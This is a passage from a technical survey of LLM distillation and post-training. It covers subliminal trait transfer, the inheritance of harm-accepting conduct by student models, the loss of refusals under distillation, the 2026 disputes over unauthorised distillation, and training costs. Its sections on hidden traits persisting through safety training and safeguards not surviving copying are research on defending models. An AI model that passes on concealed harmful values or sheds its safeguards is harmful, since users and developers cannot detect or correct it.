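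Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had more success with a KL penalty towards the base model. They kept the penalty at full strength for the first pass through the data, then gradually reduced it to zero. They trained five models on mathematics solutions from teachers that favoured a particular animal. On average, ordinary SFT raised the probability of the teacher's animal by 3.3 points and accuracy on school mathematics by 23.0 points. With the penalty, the rises were 0.9 and 22.2 points, although one model lost 7.3 points of its gain in mathematics. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well.

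This seems to conflict with the main finding of Feng, Springer and colleagues, that penalties on changes to the weights *strengthen* the transfer. The two penalties may differ because a KL penalty on the teacher's text discourages the student from matching the small shifts in probability that carry the trait. A weight penalty still rewards the student for matching them but favours simple changes, and a general liking for cats may be the simplest change that fits the numbers. This explanation is incomplete, because Feng, Springer and colleagues also found that raising DPO's $\beta$, which also keeps a student near its reference model, strengthened transfer through preference pairs. They also chose the learning rate that produced the strongest trait in each set-up, so they measured something close to a worst case.

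Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a trait that nobody suspects. The teacher writes data for several different tasks, and a developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait should change the weights by about the same amount every time, while the skills needed vary with the task. The method therefore takes the average weight change $\bar{\Delta}$ and multiplies it by the inverse of the matrix $S$, which records how the changes vary between tasks:

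$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Suppose three tasks change the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 5 and 5 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 4, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.0067 and 2, and dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill. The developer then exaggerates the resulting direction until the model brings up the trait in unrelated answers, and removes that direction from the model. In tests on animal preferences with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this suppressed the trait with almost no loss of task performance. The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret it.

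### Whether a student inherits values

A student might take over its teacher's conduct as well as a harmless preference such as a taste for owls. To test this, Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two altered versions of Qwen3-32B, one readier to accept harm to people to reach an operational goal and one more reluctant. Both answered ordinary science questions, and Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version could answer correctly. Students from other model lines trained on these answers and then faced management scenarios in which reaching a goal would put people at risk. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

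| Teacher version | Teacher (%) | Qwen2.5-7B student (%) | Granite 4.1 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9 | 31.0 | 28.1 |
| Unaltered | 50.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3 | 58.7 | 51.5 |

The two altered teachers were 31.4 points apart, and their students were 27.7 and 23.5 points apart, so the students picked up most of this difference from correct answers to science questions. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and the Granite students hardly differed.

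Part of the signal lies in the roughly 2 per cent of positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the loss reduced the gap by 64 per cent for Granite and 28 per cent for Qwen, compared with leaving out as many positions at random. Neither having another model rewrite the answers nor later safety training eliminated the gap. After DPO on general safety preferences, the Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39.3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 52.1 per cent for the student of the unaltered teacher.

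The students didn't rank in a consistent order on two tests of refusing dangerous requests. This is poor evidence that refusals don't transfer, because the altered teachers scored almost the same on those tests, so there was little difference to pass on.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic writes that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. Anthropic gives no test results for this claim, but experiments on refusals offer some support. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three safety-trained models into smaller safety-trained models of the same families, using only harmless instructions. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the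 test where distillation did the most damage.

| Student | Before (%) | After SFT on the same data (%) | After distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

Distilling from a safe teacher still made the student less safe. SFT without a teacher reduced safety about as much in Gemma and Qwen, so fine-tuning itself is probably the main cause for those two, as in the previous section. Leaving the special chat tokens out of the training text made this loss smaller in all three students, but their usefulness also improved less.

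Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for refusals when the copied data contains few dangerous requests, as data about programming and tool use probably does. Some protections, such as filters that check users' requests, are outside the model and can't be copied through its answers. But the company that copies can add its own safety training, and Tang and Yen's results suggest that a student may pick up some of its teacher's conduct along with its skills. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models usually test skill and not safety, so developers may miss both losses and gains in safety.

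### Distilling good conduct on purpose

Developers also use distillation to give a model values. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a teacher model answers prompts by following a constitution, a written description of the desired character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. The student then trains with DPO and a small SFT term, using the teacher's answers as the chosen responses and its own as the rejected ones.

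*PolicyAlign* (2026) needs no larger model because it uses on-policy self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher when given a written safety policy. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains the model first on documents that describe a constitution's rules, then on filtered answers written with the constitution in view, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that checks answers against the constitution.

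How much of a teacher's safety a student takes over also depends on whether it trains on its own text or the teacher's. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining. On-policy distillation, which trains the student on its own text, brought a student of 1.7 billion parameters close to the teacher's resistance to attacks, while training on the teacher's text could leave it less robust than ordinary safety training would. One likely reason is that an attack leads the student into text that a safe teacher would never write. A student can also learn to recite rules without following them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) prints a distilled model's response that names the relevant policies on violence and crime but is labelled "unsafe".

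### The dispute over unauthorised distillation

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of training on the output of its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Most concerned programming, tool use and agentic reasoning. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, as a reward model would, and to write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. In September Anthropic alleged much larger campaigns.

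In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Both Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to its use without permission.

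TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories had publicly answered the February allegations when its article appeared. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment after the agencies' advisory, according to ABC News in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears", and its spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's progress in AI to technological self-reliance.

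These disclosures give the number of exchanges and tokens, but they don't show how much of the resulting models' ability came from copying. The amount of data is a poor guide to this, since the s1 model gained more from its 1,000 examples than the OpenThoughts model did from its last million. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 4.3 billion tokens, so billions of copied tokens could matter a great deal in post-training, even though pretraining uses trillions.

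The advisory's sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 first appeared in January 2025, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions.

### What would show how much capability was copied

The most direct test would repeat part of a company's training with different data. One copy of its base model would train on the full dataset. A second would use the same prompts, but with answers from the company's own best model in place of the copied ones. A third would leave out the prompts that had copied answers. Comparing the first and second copies would show what the American model's answers added, and comparing the second and third would show what the prompts added. All three copies would need equal computation, repeated runs and test problems written after the data was collected. If the company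 had also used copied grades or tasks for reinforcement learning, that stage would need the same kind of test.

Such a test requires the company's data and base model, so outsiders have only weaker evidence. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting a model's answers so that they carry a watermark. This could help prove that a student was trained on those answers, but not how much it gained from them.

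Outsiders could also compare a model's gains on the skills a campaign targeted with its gains on other skills. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If MiniMax's next model had improved mainly where the new Claude model was better than the old one, copying would be a likely cause, but MiniMax's own research could produce the same pattern, because a company also works hardest on the skills it most wants.

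## What each method costs

A preference loss that needs no reference model saves computation, but computation is often the smallest item in the budget. Human-written answers, human labels and discarded training runs can all cost more than the final run.

### Counting the passes

In this section, a forward pass through the network over one prompt and its response counts as 1 unit of computation. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much arithmetic and counts as 2. SFT needs both, so it takes 3 units per response. Masking the prompt out of the loss doesn't lower this, because the network still has to process the prompt.

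In DPO, the policy's forward and backward passes over both responses take 6 units, and the reference model's forward passes over both take 2 more. SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, so they take 6 units per pair, 25 per cent less than DPO.

| Method | Data | Policy | Other networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | One response | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| SimPO or ORPO | One pair | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| DPO | One pair | 6 | 2 | 8 |
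| KTO | Two labelled responses | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| PPO | One new response | 4 | 6 | 10 |

KTO takes more compute than DPO because the policy and the reference model must also process the mismatched responses used to estimate KTO's reference point, which adds 2 units per response. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, a developer who has already run SFT on the same good responses can set the reference point to zero. KTO then takes 8 units for two responses, the same as DPO.

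The PPO row assumes four networks of equal size. The policy generates a response (1 unit), the reward, reference and value models process it (3 units), and the policy and value models are trained on it (6 units), for a total of 10. Training four times on the same batch raises the total to 28.

These counts understate how long methods that generate text during training take to run. For each token generated, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory, so it spends much of its time waiting. Handling many prompts at once reduces the waiting. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating responses to 64 prompts took 80.4 seconds one at a time and 1.9 seconds in a single batch.

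On-policy distillation with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher takes about 8 units of compute per response: 1 for the student to generate it, 4 for the teacher to process it and 3 to train the student. If the teacher generates the response and the student trains on it by SFT, the total is 7 units, and the developer can reuse the text in later passes and runs.

### Why SimPO saves less than 25 per cent

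Meng and colleagues timed SimPO against a standard version of DPO on Llama 3 8B with eight H100 processors. SimPO's run time was about 20 per cent shorter. Counting only forward and backward passes, SimPO takes 6 units per pair and DPO takes 8, a saving of 25 per cent, where one unit is a forward pass on one response. The measured saving could be smaller because both methods spend the same time updating the weights and moving data between processors. If this work is equivalent to 2 units per pair, the totals are 8 and 10, a saving of 20 per cent. Gradient checkpointing would have the same effect. It saves memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass, which adds one forward pass per response.

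Most of the remaining saving disappears if the developer computes the reference probabilities beforehand, which is possible because they don't change. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, has an option that computes them once and then discards the reference model, according to its guide *dpo trainer*.

For a single pass through the data, storing the values only moves the 2 units to an earlier step. It saves work when the values are reused. Over nine tuning runs on the same pairs, ordinary DPO takes 72 units per pair, DPO with stored values takes 56, and SimPO takes 54, so SimPO's advantage over DPO with stored values falls to less than 4 per cent.

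The unit counts also roughly match measured training times for SFT and DPO. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trained models with LoRA to compare two accounts of the same events and extract the sentences that agree, differ or appear in only one. Three passes through the data on one H100 took about 11.0 hours with SFT and 32.6 hours with DPO. The ratio is 3.0, compared with 2.7 from the unit counts.

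### Memory for an 8-billion-parameter model

Full fine-tuning with the usual optimiser, Adam, needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages take 4 bytes each. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 128 GB to train and 16 GB to keep frozen.

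| Method | Full fine-tuning (GB) | LoRA (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, SimPO or ORPO | 128 | 17 |
| DPO or KTO | 144 | 17 |
| PPO | 288 | 34 |

Dropping the reference model saves 16 of DPO's 144 GB, or 11 per cent. The figures in the table exclude activations, the intermediate results stored for the backward pass, and including them would make the percentage somewhat smaller. Meng and colleagues measured a saving of about 10 per cent in peak memory per processor, but acknowledge that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if the software ran the reference model separately. A developer who wants to keep the reference model loaded can halve its 16 GB by storing it at 8 bits per weight, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes.

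PPO needs the most memory because it trains two networks and keeps two more frozen. It needs at least four 80 GB processors, whereas SFT and DPO fit on two if the activations are small.

LoRA reduces memory use because it trains only a small adapter. At rank 16, an adapter for this model has nearly 50 million parameters and needs about 0.8 GB, plus 16 GB for the frozen base. With LoRA, DPO needs no second model, since switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model. In the PPO row, the policy and the value model are adapters on one shared base, and the reward model is separate.

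A large teacher can need far more memory than the student. Patiño and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen teacher that takes more than 400 GB, so they ran it on a separate server. Its probabilities over the full vocabulary come to about 150 million numbers for every 1,000 tokens, so the server sent only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. This teacher scored almost 10 points higher on AIME 2025 than a 30-billion-parameter one, but the 4-billion-parameter students trained from each scored about the same.

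### What the data costs

Expert answers are usually the most expensive data. If a specialist costs $100 an hour, takes half an hour to write an answer and takes six minutes to choose between two, each answer costs $50 and each preference label $10. Ranking is cheaper per pair. If the specialist ranks four responses in 12 minutes, that yields six pairs at $3.33 each, though the pairs overlap and a model probably learns less from them than from six separate pairs.

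Thumbs-up and thumbs-down records cost almost nothing to collect once a product has users. The main expense is checking them, since a user may reject a correct answer because it was unwelcome.

Model judges are far cheaper than specialists. Geng and colleagues estimate the cost of scoring the answers to Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts at $10,000. That is 3.7 cents per prompt, about 1/270 of the price of the specialist's label.

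Text written by a model is also cheap, but generating it can cost more than training on it. In small SFT runs with Qwen3-8B, *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) spent 1.58 GPU hours generating attempts, 1.19 rewriting and checking them, and 0.55 on training. Producing the data therefore took 83 per cent of the GPU time. At $2 per GPU hour, the price that *Olmo 3* uses for an H100, the whole run would have cost less than $7.

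At a much larger scale, producing synthetic data can also emit more carbon than the final training runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that generating and filtering synthetic data for Olmo 3 emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final training runs, including pretraining.

### GPU hours in open training reports

Few developers publish how much compute each stage uses. *Olmo 3* gives durations and processor counts for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, enough to calculate GPU hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, lists GPU hours directly. Mahadik and colleagues give totals for their DPO experiments, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) gives an upper limit for reinforcement learning on models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

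| Model | Stage | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | One SFT run | 9,216 (H100) |
| Olmo 3 32B | One DPO run | up to 1,152 (H100) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 21 extra days of reinforcement learning | 112,896 (H100) |
| Indic model | All SFT in the final version | 17,205 (H200) |
| Indic model | Reinforcement learning, 40 steps | 763 (H200) |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO on 258,622 pairs | 105 (H100) |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO on 60,000 pairs | 19 (H100) |
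| 4 to 12 billion parameters | One reinforcement learning run | up to 960 (A100) |

DPO takes little compute in all these reports, while the compute for reinforcement learning depends mainly on how much text the model generates. Olmo 3's reasoning model generated more than 10,000 tokens per response on average. Morrison and colleagues report 96,561 GPU hours for DPO and reinforcement learning on this model, and 7,128 for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together on the version without long reasoning. Their figure for the reasoning model is lower than the table's 112,896 hours, perhaps because the two reports treat interruptions or model versions differently.

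Generation used 87 per cent of the energy in the reasoning model's DPO and reinforcement learning stages. The processors that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new responses. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using 3.9 to 5.4 processors for generation for each one used for training. The Beam model's reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 processors for roughly four weeks, or about 7 million GPU hours, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. On-policy distillation avoids much of this computation when a good teacher exists, as the tenfold saving in the Qwen3 experiment showed.

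The gap is also wide for small models. *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three tasks, using 0.67 to 1.5 GPU hours for SFT and 92 to 108 for reinforcement learning. Part of the difference arises because SFT used LoRA and reinforcement learning did not.

More computation doesn't always produce a better model. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, GRPO took 160 to 320 GPU hours, at least 14 times as many as SFT. At finding sentences that agree, Qwen3-8B scored 60.0 after SFT, 55.6 after GRPO and 46.3 after DPO, compared with 40.7 using the best prompt alone. The task had known correct answers, which suits SFT because it trains a model to imitate such answers.

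The software and the way it divides the work also affect training time. With 60,000 pairs, Mahadik and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model took no longer to train than their 8-billion-parameter one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that post-training a one-billion-parameter model took 66.0 GPU hours. Faster settings made SFT 3.12 times as fast and left DPO unchanged. This cut the total time by 55 per cent, which is more than replacing DPO with SimPO could save.

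Final runs use only a small part of the total compute. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 82 per cent of Olmo 3's GPU hours, excluding data generation. For DPO the share was 97 per cent, or about 33 GPU hours of development for each GPU hour of final runs. Mahadik and colleagues' search over 15 settings for Qwen3-8B took 1,578 GPU hours for training and 500 for evaluation, which would cost about $4,200 at $2 per GPU hour. They found that comparing runs after the first 20 to 30 per cent of training often gives a useful ranking of the settings, so a developer can stop the weaker runs early.

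### A budget for a small team

Suppose a small team wants to adapt an 8-billion-parameter chat model to insurance claims. It pays specialists at the rates assumed above, pays $2 per GPU hour, and tries nine settings for each method. Answers average 1,000 tokens, and using a teacher model costs $10 per million tokens. Specialists check 500 items at $10 each when a model or users supply the data, or when a teacher grades the student.

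Mahadik and colleagues report 19 hours for 60,000 pairs, and the estimates for the other methods, except PPO, scale that rate by the number of passes through the data. SFT makes three passes and the preference methods make one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes four responses to each prompt, and the estimate multiplies the pass count by four to allow for slow generation. The PPO estimate is the upper limit of 960 hours per run.

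| Method and data | Data cost ($) | GPU hours | GPU cost ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, 20,000 existing user ratings | 5,000 | 42 | 85 | 5,085 |
| SFT, 10,000 teacher answers | 5,100 | 32 | 63 | 5,163 |
| DPO, 10,000 pairs labelled by a model | 5,370 | 28 | 56 | 5,426 |
| On-policy distillation, 10,000 prompts | 5,000 | 450 | 900 | 5,900 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs labelled by specialists | 50,000 | 14 | 28 | 50,028 |
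| PPO, the same 5,000 pairs | 50,000 | 8,640 | 17,280 | 67,280 |
| SFT, 2,000 specialist answers | 100,000 | 6 | 13 | 100,013 |

Most of the cost in every row is specialists' time. SimPO would save about $7 on the specialist-labelled pairs, less than the price of one label. The four cheapest options are within about $800 of each other, roughly a day of an engineer's time at the same hourly rate, so quality and the data the team already has are better grounds for choosing among them. Every option also needs a test set, and 300 questions with specialist answers would add $15,000, nearly three times the cost of the cheapest option.

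Several assumptions can change the ranking:

- **Existing ratings.** If the product has no users yet, paying people $5 per rating would cost $100,000, and KTO would go from the cheapest option to the most expensive.
- **The teacher's knowledge.** If half of the teacher's answers are wrong and a specialist takes 15 minutes to correct each one, the corrections cost $125,000. SFT on teacher answers would then cost more than SFT on specialist answers.
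- **The number of examples.** In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, a quarter of the training data gave an agreement score of 57.8, compared with 60.0 for all of it. If 500 specialist answers were enough here too, they would cost $25,000, half as much as the specialist-labelled pairs.
- **Specialists' pay.** At $20 an hour, SFT on specialist answers falls to about $20,000 and PPO to about $27,000, which makes PPO the most expensive option.
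- **Response length.** With answers of 10,000 tokens, on-policy distillation would cost at least $14,000, while SFT on teacher answers would cost about $6,600.
- **Checkable answers.** If a program can verify the answers, reinforcement learning needs no preference labels or reward model. Even at the full 960 hours per run, it would cost about $17,000, well below any option that relies on specialists for all its data.
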